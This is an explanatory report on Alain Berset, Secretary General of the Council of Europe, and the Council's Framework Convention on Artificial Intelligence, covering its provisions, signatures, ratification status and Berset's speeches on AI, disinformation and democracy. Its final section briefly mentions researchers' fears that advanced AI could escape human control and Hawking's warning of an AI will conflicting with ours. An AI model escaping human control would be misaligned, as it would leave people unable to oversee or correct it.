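# Alain Berset and the Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention

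## Who is Alain Berset, and what does the AI Convention ask of states?

Alain Berset is a Swiss economist and politician who has been Secretary General of the Council of Europe since 18 September 2024. The Council is a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. Berset has promoted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention", treaty no. 225), the first binding international treaty on AI, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiations ended six months before he took office, and the Convention opened for signature thirteen days before his term began.

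### Career and office

Berset, a native of Fribourg, studied political science and then economics at the University of Neuchâtel, where he received his doctorate in 2005. The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists research posts in Neuchâtel and Hamburg and a job advising the canton of Neuchâtel's economics department. In 2003 he joined the Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, as its youngest member, and he later presided over it.

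From 2012 to 2023 Berset sat in the Federal Council, the Swiss government, as head of the Federal Department of Home Affairs. According to his official Council of Europe biography, his portfolio covered health, social affairs, culture and equality, and he was health minister throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. He was president of the Confederation in 2018 and again in 2023, when he signed the Reykjavik Declaration for Switzerland at a Council of Europe summit. This links him faintly to the treaty's origins, because the explanatory report published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists that declaration among the political texts that inspired the negotiations.

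The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, elected Berset Secretary General on 25 June 2024 for a five-year term. Agence Europe's *Former Swiss President Alain Berset elected Secretary General of Council of Europe* reported that he needed two rounds. He won 114 of 245 valid ballots against the Estonian former culture minister Indrek Saar and the outgoing European justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. He is the first Swiss in the post.

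The office gives him a platform and a staff, but no authority over governments. Under the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), the Committee of Ministers acts for the organisation, and each member state's foreign minister has one vote on it. The Secretary General answers to the committee for the secretariat's work and submits the yearly budget to it. He may not take instructions from any single government. He also submits finished treaties to states for ratification and keeps their ratification documents, a role that CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration, traces to a 1951 resolution.

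His tasks under the Convention are also procedural. He receives declarations and ratifications, notifies states of them and convenes the parties' meetings (Council of Europe, 2024). He can press governments to sign, but he cannot commit them to anything or propose amendments. If a country outside Europe took no part in the drafting and wants to join, the Committee of Ministers must invite it, with the consent of every existing party.

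### How the Convention came about

Work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up an ad hoc committee to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee concluded from its study that a treaty was needed, as the Council of Europe director Hanne Juncher (2024) recounted in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a speech to a policy summit. In December 2021 the committee adopted a paper on what such a treaty might contain. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022, and the Committee of Ministers instructed it to write a binding text of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". Its members elected the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider as chair, and he led the negotiations until they ended in March 2024.

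The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the convention with the European Union, which negotiated for its own 27 members, and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. The choice of partners explains much of the text's looseness. The explanatory report repeatedly states that the text leaves room for differences between legal systems, and several of the negotiating states shared neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor EU law with the rest.

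The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. Leblanc reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* that Berset's predecessor, the Croatian Marija Pejčinović Burić, presented it at the time as an answer to the need for a standard that states on different continents could support. She was still in office when the treaty opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius on 5 September, and she was the first to call for quick ratification.

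Leblanc's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who wrote on the day of the first signatures that "Europe's AI Act is going global". The Convention is compatible with the AI Act but is a different kind of instrument. The Act is an EU regulation that places detailed duties directly on the companies and bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU market, while the Convention is a treaty that binds states from several continents to general principles and does not expressly regulate the market. EU members that join the Convention still apply EU rules among themselves.

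### What a party takes on

A party is a state or organisation that has ratified the treaty and for which it is in force. Article 1 obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures, and to scale them to the severity and probability of the harm. "Maintain" means that a government may rely on its existing data protection or anti-discrimination law if it finds that law sufficient. The drafters also accept administrative guidance, case law and industry agreements as possible measures. The Convention's purpose, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, is to make sure that a party's existing obligations also apply where AI is involved, and it does not create new human rights.

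The Convention uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The duties cover such a system from design and data collection to retirement, wherever it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare to the Secretary General whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by other measures. The treaty excludes national defence entirely and has exemptions for national security and research.

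The convention first places two general obligations on parties. One is to keep AI activities consistent with human rights law. The other, in Article 5, is to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. Under the same article, parties must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters add that none of this changes existing standards on freedom of expression, including those on political advertising.

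Articles 7 to 13 then set out seven principles, which the drafters deliberately kept general:

- **Human dignity and individual autonomy.** AI should not reduce people to data points or take decisions about their lives out of their control. The drafters included autonomy partly because AI systems are able to imitate and manipulate.
- **Transparency and oversight.** Requirements have to fit the context and extend to identifying AI-generated content, for instance by labels or watermarks. The explanatory report concedes that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a given output, so that transparency is a question of degree.
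- **Accountability and responsibility.** Someone must answer for adverse impacts, which requires a way to trace a decision back to a person or organisation.
- **Equality and non-discrimination.** Parties undertake to work against existing inequalities as well as to forbid discrimination. The drafters locate bias in developers, in training data and in users who trust a machine's output too readily.
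- **Privacy and personal data protection.** Individuals must have effective safeguards under the domestic and international law that applies to them.
- **Reliability.** Parties take measures "as appropriate" to promote it, which could include quality and security requirements.
- **Safe innovation.** The Convention merely calls on parties to enable controlled environments in which developers can test systems under a regulator's supervision.

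The wording weakens towards the end of the list. A party must adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" privacy protection, but it has almost no duty on safe innovation that another party could accuse it of breaching.

The provisions on remedies are more concrete. For example, a public office might refuse someone a welfare benefit largely because of an algorithm's assessment. If the system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires the state to ensure that relevant information about it is documented, given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, made available to the claimant. The information must be sufficient for the claimant to contest the decision and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. The claimant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. These protections depend largely on two thresholds. The system's effect on rights must be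 significant, and the decision must at least be "substantially informed" by its output. Each party decides what those expressions mean, within its human rights obligations.

Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects the enjoyment of rights. The drafters give the example of human review, before or after a decision is made, by people with the necessary competence and authority. Parties must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot on a government website would probably trigger this duty, but a covert police operation would not, because the notice would defeat its purpose.

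Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Testing before first use and after significant changes is required only "where appropriate". A state may place these duties on the organisations that build and run the systems, or sort systems into risk categories by regulation. It can use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method, to assess the risks. The treaty itself prohibits no use of AI, but each party must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

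The parties mostly supervise themselves. Each must have one or more independent and impartial bodies to oversee compliance, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. The explanatory report allows these bodies to be part of a government department if they are functionally independent. Internationally, every party reports to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings, help settle disputes and make recommendations, but the recommendations are not legally binding. The Council of Europe's overview page makes the Conference sound stronger than it is by describing it as determining how far parties implement the treaty. The Convention creates no court and no procedure for individuals to complain to the Conference.

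Even who can trigger a meeting is not quite clear. Under the treaty, the Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. According to a sentence in the explanatory report, he can act only on such a request. The treaty should prevail, since the report is by its own terms not an authoritative interpretation. On that reading, Berset could convene the parties on his own initiative once there are enough of them.

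### From signature to entry into force

Signing alone does not impose these duties. A state that signs a treaty formally declares that it supports the treaty and intends to consider joining. A state, or the EU, consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty.

The Convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. As of June 2026, the Council of Europe listed one ratification, from the EU, which counts towards the five but not the three because it is not a member state. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends, so if the decisive ratification arrived on 10 January, it would enter into force on 1 May. Any signatory that ratifies later goes through the same wait. States that took no part in the drafting cannot join until the treaty is in force, so Berset's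 appeals to them can have no legal result before then.

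## How has Berset urged states to join, and which have done so?

Berset has presented the Convention as a treaty for the whole world, and signatures have come in slowly. The first ten signatories signed on the opening day, before he took office. Another eleven signed between November 2024 and June 2026, bringing the total to twenty states and the European Union. Only the EU has ratified, so the Convention is not yet in force.

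### The signatures and the speeches

Published totals often differ by one, because some writers count only states and others include the EU. The dates below come from the convention's signature list in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Date | New signatories | States | Total with the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, EU | 9 | 10 |
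| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 10 | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | 12 | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 13 | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 14 | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 15 | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 16 | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 17 | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 18 | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 19 | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 20 | 21 |

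Montenegro was the first to sign during Berset's term. Canada and Japan followed on the second day of the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris. According to Berset's website, they joined eleven earlier signatories, including the EU. Their signatures doubled the number of signatory states from outside the Council of Europe from two, the United States and Israel, to four.

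On 12 May 2025, Berset spoke in Strasbourg at the opening of EuroDIG, a yearly forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. He said that 14 states and the EU had signed the convention and that "momentum is growing", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening* (2025). His count matches the dated list. Digital Watch's summary of the session mistakenly reports that he said 31 states.

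At EuroDIG, Berset based his argument on how fast the technology is moving and how easily it crosses borders. He recalled a dinner at the Élysée Palace during the Paris summit, where someone asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, where AI would be in five years, and Altman said he had no idea. Berset argued that if the people who build AI cannot tell what comes next, everyone else needs something solid to hold on to, such as the Convention. He also pointed out that the WannaCry ransomware had struck computers in 150 countries exactly eight years earlier, and said that no country or company could cope alone.

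Berset then called on his listeners to help in "shaping guardrails for AI", but he named no government he wanted to sign and did not mention ratification, although no signatory had yet ratified. Ukraine signed three days later, too soon for the speech to have been the cause, since a government has to authorise a signature beforehand. Uruguay signed in September. In December, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the eighteenth signatory, again counting the EU, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025).

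Berset was gloomier at Davos on 20 January 2026. A year earlier, he said, people had widely believed that Europe led in regulating AI while the United States and China led in building it. Now there was a debate about simplifying Europe's rules, critics were warning that this could weaken them, and he feared "a race to the bottom" in which governments compete by lowering standards. In the published text, Berset (2026), in *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, put the number of signatories at "close to twenty states and the European Union", though the actual number of states was seventeen. This time he did mention ratification, and told his largely Swiss audience that he looked forward to Switzerland's.

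Armenia signed a week after the speech and North Macedonia in May. By then the EU was close to ratifying, which required the European Parliament's consent. The Parliament gave it in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The vote cleared the way for ratification, although European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as consent to the EU's signature, which dates from September 2024. Ratifying would require little of the EU because, according to the same report, the AI Act and related EU laws already set a higher standard of protection than the Convention does.

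The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, at a Committee of Ministers session that Berset attended (Council of Europe, 2026). It declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to private companies by enforcing the AI Act. When it signed, Norway had also promised to apply them to private actors, but without committing to a particular law. Ukraine chose the treaty's other option and will use "other appropriate measures" for companies. It also excluded its Russian-occupied territory until the occupation ends.

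The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the EU as the Convention's first party, though strictly the EU will become one only when the treaty takes effect.

Albania signed in June 2026, and the Council of Europe had announced no further signatures and no second ratification by 24 November. In the autumn the Council concentrated on training. Thirty policy makers, health professionals and others attended a course in Paris in September on HUDERIA, the Council's risk assessment method, and local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended another in November. The method is easier to spread than the treaty because governments can use it without ratifying the treaty.

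### What entry into force still requires

The Convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay alone would therefore not bring it into force. Because of the three-month waiting period, the earliest it can now take effect is 1 April 2027, and only if all the missing ratifications arrive before the end of December 2026.

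It is less clear whether EU countries could supply some of them. The treaty allows it, because any of the Council of Europe's 46 member states may sign, and the text includes a rule for dealings between parties that belong to the EU. European Interest also describes the Convention as open to EU member states. The obstacle is EU law, which bars members from concluding a treaty by themselves where the Union has exclusive competence, and the AI Act covers much of the same ground as the Convention.

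When it ratified, the EU declared that the Convention applies throughout the territory of the EU treaties "with regard to the competence of the Union". The declaration covers all 27 members, but only in matters within the Union's competence, and leaves open whether a member could ratify separately for other matters. None of the 27 has signed in more than two years. Their governments appear to consider the EU's ratification sufficient, so in practice the three Council of Europe member states needed will have to come from outside the EU.

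Nineteen member states are outside the EU, and fifteen of them have signed the convention, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. For most of the fifteen, ratification should not require much new law. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt most EU market law through the European Economic Area. States have been willing to sign, but few have completed the national procedures needed to ratify.

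### How global is the treaty?

At EuroDIG and again at Davos, Berset said the Convention was "built not just for Europe" and was meant for any country that wants AI to serve its population. At Davos he added that it is binding but flexible and can work across different legal systems and cultures. A Council of Europe brochure quotes his blunter warning in *TIME* that a world unable to agree on rules will leave AI to "those who answer to no one".

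The list of signatories partly supports him. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are spread over three continents, and a purely European treaty would not have attracted them. But six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. No African state took part in the negotiations or has signed. Countries that did not take part in the negotiations cannot yet join, so the treaty is still closed to most of the world, although Berset describes it as open to every like-minded country.

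China did not take part in drafting the Convention and has not signed it, so it has no duties under it. In his Davos speech, Berset identified the race to build AI with two states, one of which was China.

The other is the United States, whose position has changed since it signed under President Biden. In February 2025, on the day Canada and Japan signed the Convention, the United States declined to endorse the closing statement of the Paris summit, where Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Trump administration has not withdrawn the signature, however, and the Council of Europe still counted it in September 2026.

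The Convention creates no such control because its parties mostly supervise themselves, so an American government could ratify it without contradicting Kratsios. The current government has shown little sign that it intends to. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would withdraw from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The same month, Berset told his Davos audience that people who had helped shape Europe's AI rules were facing sanctions. He named no country, but four weeks earlier the United States had barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entry.

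The brochure's claim of "21 signatories including all G7 members" is misleading as a description of who signed. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed, but France, Germany and Italy have not. The claim holds only if the EU's signature counts for those three. This is defensible for matters within EU competence, but a reader would take the claim to mean that all seven governments had signed.

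### The Budapest precedent

To show that a Council of Europe treaty can spread beyond Europe, Berset mainly points to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. At EuroDIG he called it "still the cornerstone of international cooperation" in its field. The treaty dates from November 2001, although at Davos he dated it to fifteen years ago.

The Budapest Convention's wide membership helps Berset's case. About 80 states have joined it, including Argentina, Australia, Ghana, Japan and the United States, and many of them had no part in writing it. China and Russia have not joined, but a treaty drafted in Strasbourg can evidently become a widely used standard without them.

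The AI Convention is progressing more slowly than the cybercrime treaty did. Thirty states signed the cybercrime treaty on its first day, while nine states and the EU signed the AI Convention on its first day. Both treaties set the same threshold for entry into force. The cybercrime treaty reached it in March 2004 and took effect on 1 July, about 31 months after it opened. The cybercrime treaty had four ratifications at 27 months, the AI Convention's age in December 2026. The AI Convention has one, and would have to take effect on 1 April 2027 to match the older treaty's pace.

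Part of the gap comes from the EU's role. The first five countries to ratify the cybercrime treaty were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all but Albania now belong to the EU. The EU has ratified the AI Convention on its own behalf, so there is one ratification where there might have been several. Its early commitment gave Berset his first success but also left fewer states likely to ratify next.

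The two treaties also give governments different reasons to join. A party to the cybercrime treaty can ask other parties to preserve and hand over electronic evidence, which its police and prosecutors need for ordinary cases, and the benefit grows with each new member. The AI Convention mainly obliges a state to supervise AI at home. It provides for cooperation and the exchange of information, but a government loses little of practical use by staying out. The cybercrime treaty's spread is therefore weaker evidence than Berset suggests.

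States that are slow to ratify may still do so, however. The United States took almost five years to ratify the cybercrime treaty after signing it, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen.

### Switzerland's timetable

Switzerland would be a natural early party because a Swiss diplomat chaired the negotiations, Berset is a former Swiss president, and at Davos he cited the country as an example of how the Convention works in practice. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Convention and ordered a draft bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, signed the Convention in March 2025 during an official visit to Strasbourg, according to the Council of Europe (2025).

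Preparations have continued since then. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting, chaired by Rösti, on measures to accompany the treaty, such as voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and technical standards. In September the Council of Europe marked the Convention's second anniversary with a conference at ETH Zurich, whose programme included Switzerland's path to ratification.

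The end-of-2026 deadline applies only to the draft. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and both chambers must approve it. Opponents may then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures for a referendum. Ratification before 2028 looks unlikely on that schedule, so Switzerland will probably still be only a signatory when Geneva hosts the next global AI summit in 2027. Switzerland took almost ten years to ratify the cybercrime treaty.

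### The agreement with Microsoft

Berset has also sought support from companies, which he said at Davos "cannot stand aside". In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced an agreement with Microsoft on a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Berset met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for the occasion. Daws (2026) reports in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* that the two sides signed in Strasbourg and that the agreement covers AI and responsible technological development.

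Both sides have committed to working together towards those aims. The agreement does not make Microsoft subject to the Convention, which only states and the EU can join, and does not bring the Convention closer to entering into force.

Microsoft has worked with the Council of Europe since 2006, originally on cybercrime. In 2017, it was one of eight technology companies that exchanged letters with Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, when the organisation sought the industry's help in promoting an open and safe internet. An agreement from 2013 suggests how such a partnership can support a treaty. The Council of Europe (2013) announced that, under the agreement, Microsoft would contribute to a project that helped countries in all regions implement the Budapest Convention, which had already been in force for nine years. The project's activities were planned for 2014 to 2016.

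## What does Berset say AI does to democracy?

Berset argues that AI damages the shared facts and independent judgment that voters rely on, faster than the law can respond. He concludes that governments should treat this damage as a security issue. He develops the argument across speeches at EuroDIG, UN headquarters and Davos, and in *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, a 2026 essay in *TIME*. Most steps in the argument are plausible, but he offers little evidence for several.

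### Technology moves faster than law

At EuroDIG in May 2025, according to the Digital Watch transcript, Berset said that a child born in 1925 lived to see empires fall and a man walk on the moon. He said changes on that scale now take years or less, and called this "the acceleration of history".

In a speech at UN headquarters, Berset compared the histories of computing and human rights. In 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and weeks later European states signed the European Convention on Human Rights in Rome. In 1989 the Berlin Wall fell and a scientist at CERN sketched the World Wide Web. Since then, he said, technology has kept advancing, while rights and trust take "one step forward, two steps back". The published text is undated, but it refers to 2022 as three years earlier, which suggests 2025. Berset mistakenly places Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in the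 winter after ChatGPT's release. It began nine months before the release.

Others share his premise. Bergamini (2026), an Italian parliamentarian reporting to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, found that efforts to make AI safe and bring it under democratic rules are not keeping up with innovation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told UN News (2026) that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The Convention is an example, since it was still being prepared when ChatGPT appeared and has yet to take effect.

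Berset wants laws that do not depend on a particular technology. In a passage from the *TIME* essay that the Council of Europe reprints in a brochure, he says such laws "cannot apply only to the AI we know today". This helps to explain why the Convention consists of general principles. These can cover systems that nobody had built in 2024, but each government must work out what they require.

### False images and rewarded outrage

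In his January 2026 Davos speech, *Towards effective AI governance*, Berset (2026) described how AI had shaped several crises in the preceding days and weeks. AI-generated videos showed supposed celebrations in Venezuela, and images appeared of children in Greenland waving American flags. In Iran, he said, the protests and the repression were real, yet people questioned the facts almost immediately. Fabricated content filled the gaps left by censorship and blackouts.

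The Iranian example is the most serious of the three. A fake can persuade people that something happened when it did not, but once fakes are common, people can also dismiss genuine footage. A government that represses protesters benefits if viewers assume that the evidence is fake. Berset was careless about Venezuela. He spoke of people "celebrating events that never happened", but American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January, and the videos invented only the celebrations.

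Berset did not say how many people saw or believed these images. He also said recent elections across Europe had "come under pressure", but did not name any. The research supports him only in part. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that about half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. They argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

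Berset's Davos examples of political deception are all images and videos, but chatbots that argue with voters may be a greater danger to elections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris to likely Trump voters, who moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

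He also blames the platforms that distribute content. At EuroDIG he said that "algorithms reward outrage over truth", and at the UN and at Davos he said that outrage cannot be democracy's business model. He has better support for this claim. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared Twitter's ranking of posts with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The study did not test whether the ranking also favoured falsehoods, which is the other half of Berset's claim.

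His EuroDIG speech conflates several technologies. He illustrated what happens when "digital power goes unchecked" with the WannaCry attack of 2017, which he said had shut down hospitals, forced ambulances to reroute and cost more than €4 billion. WannaCry was conventional malware that spread through a flaw in Windows. The attack is a good argument for international cooperation on cybercrime, but it isn't evidence about AI because it didn't involve any.

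In the same speech, he warned that AI could repeat and amplify sexism, racism and exclusion. He said these problems "are not accidental" but result from design choices and demand "courageous corrections". If people's choices cause the harm, someone can be held responsible for it, which suits a treaty built partly on accountability. However, the Convention's drafters did not trace bias to developers alone. Bias can also come from how an organisation such as a welfare office uses a system, and a company may not fix that by correcting the design.

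### Digital abuse and outsourced judgment

At Davos, Berset then turned to harm "closer to everyday life": AI systems that digitally undress women and children. He named no product, but earlier that month the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X over such images made with its chatbot, Grok. According to the UN, Annalena Baerbock, the president of its General Assembly, later cited reported figures that 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 per cent target women and girls. Berset did not explain how this abuse weakens democracy. One likely way is by driving women out of public life, but the abuse violates their rights whatever its effect on democracy.

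Berset was more explicit about AI's effect on thinking and learning. He said that children use AI for homework, students use it for essays, and "entire populations begin to outsource judgment". He described the consequences as already visible, with literacy and critical thinking declining and instant reaction replacing reflection. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) records that two days later, also at Davos, the author Rachel Botsman warned of cognitive atrophy as people hand their thinking over to AI.

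The worry is reasonable, but the claim about literacy goes further than the evidence. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, found that literacy had fallen or stagnated over about a decade in most of the countries it compared. But the OECD finished testing in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so chatbots cannot explain that decline. Berset asserted that they are adding to it now, which may be true, but he cited no study.

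### Why he calls it democratic security

In the *TIME* essay, Berset calls the rise of AI "a test of democratic security", by which he means security that rests on rights, institutions and law. The idea is wider than AI and is mainly a response to rearmament. In Newsweek's *The West's Perfect Storm* (2025), he called for huge investment in "comprehensive security", beyond the "hard security" that the EU had pledged €800 billion for that year. He said instability had destroyed people's trust in institutions.

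Berset asked Swiss parliamentarians in Bern on 28 October 2026 what security Europeans are really buying if armies grow while democratic control over them shrinks. Blick's account of the visit, in *«Heureux et un peu ému»* (2026), does not mention AI.

In Berset's argument, AI affects democracy through information. He told the Parliamentary Assembly in January 2026 that the new element was "the acceleration of crises", accompanied by a constant flow of information and the volatility it creates, according to Agence Europe's *Europe, at a fork in the road, must choose democratic security*. A hostile government can exploit that volatility to turn citizens against their own institutions, and weapons offer little protection against this. The label "democratic security" may also help Berset politically, because it gives foreign ministers a reason to take up a subject they might otherwise leave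 to digital ministries. However, the label fits the Convention awkwardly because the treaty excludes national defence.

### The New Democratic Pact for Europe

In 2025 Berset launched the New Democratic Pact for Europe, his main programme for democratic security. It is a consultation on how to stop democratic decline and imposes no duties on states. Berset (2025) made the case for it in a Euronews opinion piece shortly after Romania's presidential election. He argued that Nicușor Dan's victory might bring only a temporary reprieve, and that military aid to Ukraine and the territorial integrity of neighbouring countries had depended on the result.

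Berset's 2026 annual report, which he presented to foreign ministers in Chișinău on 15 May, describes the state of the Pact. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe highlights role of democracy and AI governance in security* (2026), the report covers six areas: disinformation, elections, social rights, equality, the freedom of civil society to operate, and the beneficial use of digital technology and AI, which includes defence against cyber threats.

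AI therefore appears by name as something to encourage, while much of the harm Berset attributes to it falls under disinformation and elections. The first phase of the consultation runs until December 2026. It also covers data protection and the media, and the Council of Europe took it to EuroDIG 2026 in Brussels, as Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 debate strengthens Council of Europe digital governance push* (2026) reported.

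In Chișinău the ministers also agreed to work towards a framework convention on foreign information manipulation and interference, according to alainberset.ch's *The Council of Europe is a "geopolitical force"*. Such a treaty could deal directly with the false content that Berset described at Davos, which the AI Convention addresses mainly through the general duty in Article 5.

### What he would do about it

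Berset does not regard AI as harmful in itself. "If technology can spread lies, it can also detect them", he said at UN headquarters, adding that it can help to fight crime even though criminals can use it too. He gave no example of either benefit. In June 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly similarly resolved that AI "should not be demonised" and could increase public participation if governed well, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI*.

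At EuroDIG, Berset proposed four remedies: developers should build human rights into the technology, platforms should disclose how they promote or silence content, AI-generated content should carry labels, and the public should learn to question what it sees. He insisted that this was about responsibility, not censorship. In a later appeal on hate speech, he went further and asked for "concrete consequences" when platforms boost harmful content, according to Agence Europe's *Hate speech is a challenge to democracy itself*. He said the rules should be clear, proportionate and based on the European Convention on Human Rights.

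These remedies address some of the problems he describes better than others. Labels work when the person who makes an image is honest or the software adds them automatically, but a foreign intelligence service will not label its own fakes. Labels also would not have solved the problem he saw in Iran, where people doubted real events, because footage without a label can still be fake. Disclosure lets researchers and regulators see how a platform ranks posts, but it does not oblige the platform to rank them differently. EU law already requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, so Berset's request for disclosure would change more outside the EU than inside it.

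Public education is the slowest of the four, but it best addresses his worry about people outsourcing their judgment. The Convention supports it in Article 20, which requires parties to encourage digital literacy in all segments of the population.

### A race to the bottom, or too many rules?

At Davos, Berset warned governments about a "race to the bottom" on AI rules. A government that fears strict rules will drive AI companies elsewhere has a reason to loosen its own, and if every government does this, all may end up with less protection than they would have chosen together. Berset said the danger was that governments would come to see safeguards as friction, though he did not think regulation was collapsing. He also cited critics who feared that Europe could lose its capacity to set the rules through "what is framed as pragmatism".

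Berset did not say which proposals he meant. Two months earlier, the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which fits his description of rules under pressure. But he gave no example of governments undercutting one another, which a race would require.

Many in Swiss business and politics see a greater danger in too much regulation. Swissinfo reported in 2025 that Urs Hölzle, a Swiss-American computer scientist at Google, called the EU "stuck in a defensive mindset" and focused almost entirely on risks. digitalswitzerland's *Shaping Switzerland's path to AI governance* recommends a "less is more" approach that builds on existing laws. The association also hosted the lunch where Berset gave his warning.

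Albert Rösti, the minister who signed the Convention for Switzerland, said in Geneva on 8 July 2026 that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026) reported that he wanted essential rules that would not slow innovation. In his official address that day, he said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another" (Rösti, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, 2026).

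Berset had said almost the same at EuroDIG, where he called regulation and innovation potential partners. The two men agree on the principle but differ on how much regulation it requires, which neither has specified in these speeches. Berset made his position even less clear at Davos by praising Switzerland's "pragmatic, sector-specific approach" a few minutes after passing on the warning about pragmatism. digitalswitzerland commends the Swiss model in nearly the same words. A binding treaty with common minimum standards is a sensible response to a race to the bottom, but the Convention lets each party choose its own measures, so the minimum it sets is low.

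Other Swiss politicians dispute Rösti's view. In the column *IA*, Hurni (2026), a Social Democratic member of the Council of States, equated minimal regulation with maximum danger. Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that in October, members of the National Council from every parliamentary group demanded that the 2027 Geneva summit focus on the global risks of AI.

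### Does he address loss of control?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Berset came closest to this subject at Davos, where he quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but he did not elaborate. In the 2016 speech that Berset quoted, Hawking explained the remark by warning that AI could one day develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours.

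Berset then said that "if states do not shape AI, AI will shape states". In context, he was calling on governments to regulate AI, not describing a machine taking power. In his EuroDIG, UN and Davos speeches, the danger comes from people who misuse AI, companies that design it badly and citizens who rely on it too much. He did not raise the question of control, though Sam Altman's admission that he could not foresee the next five years might have led Berset to it.

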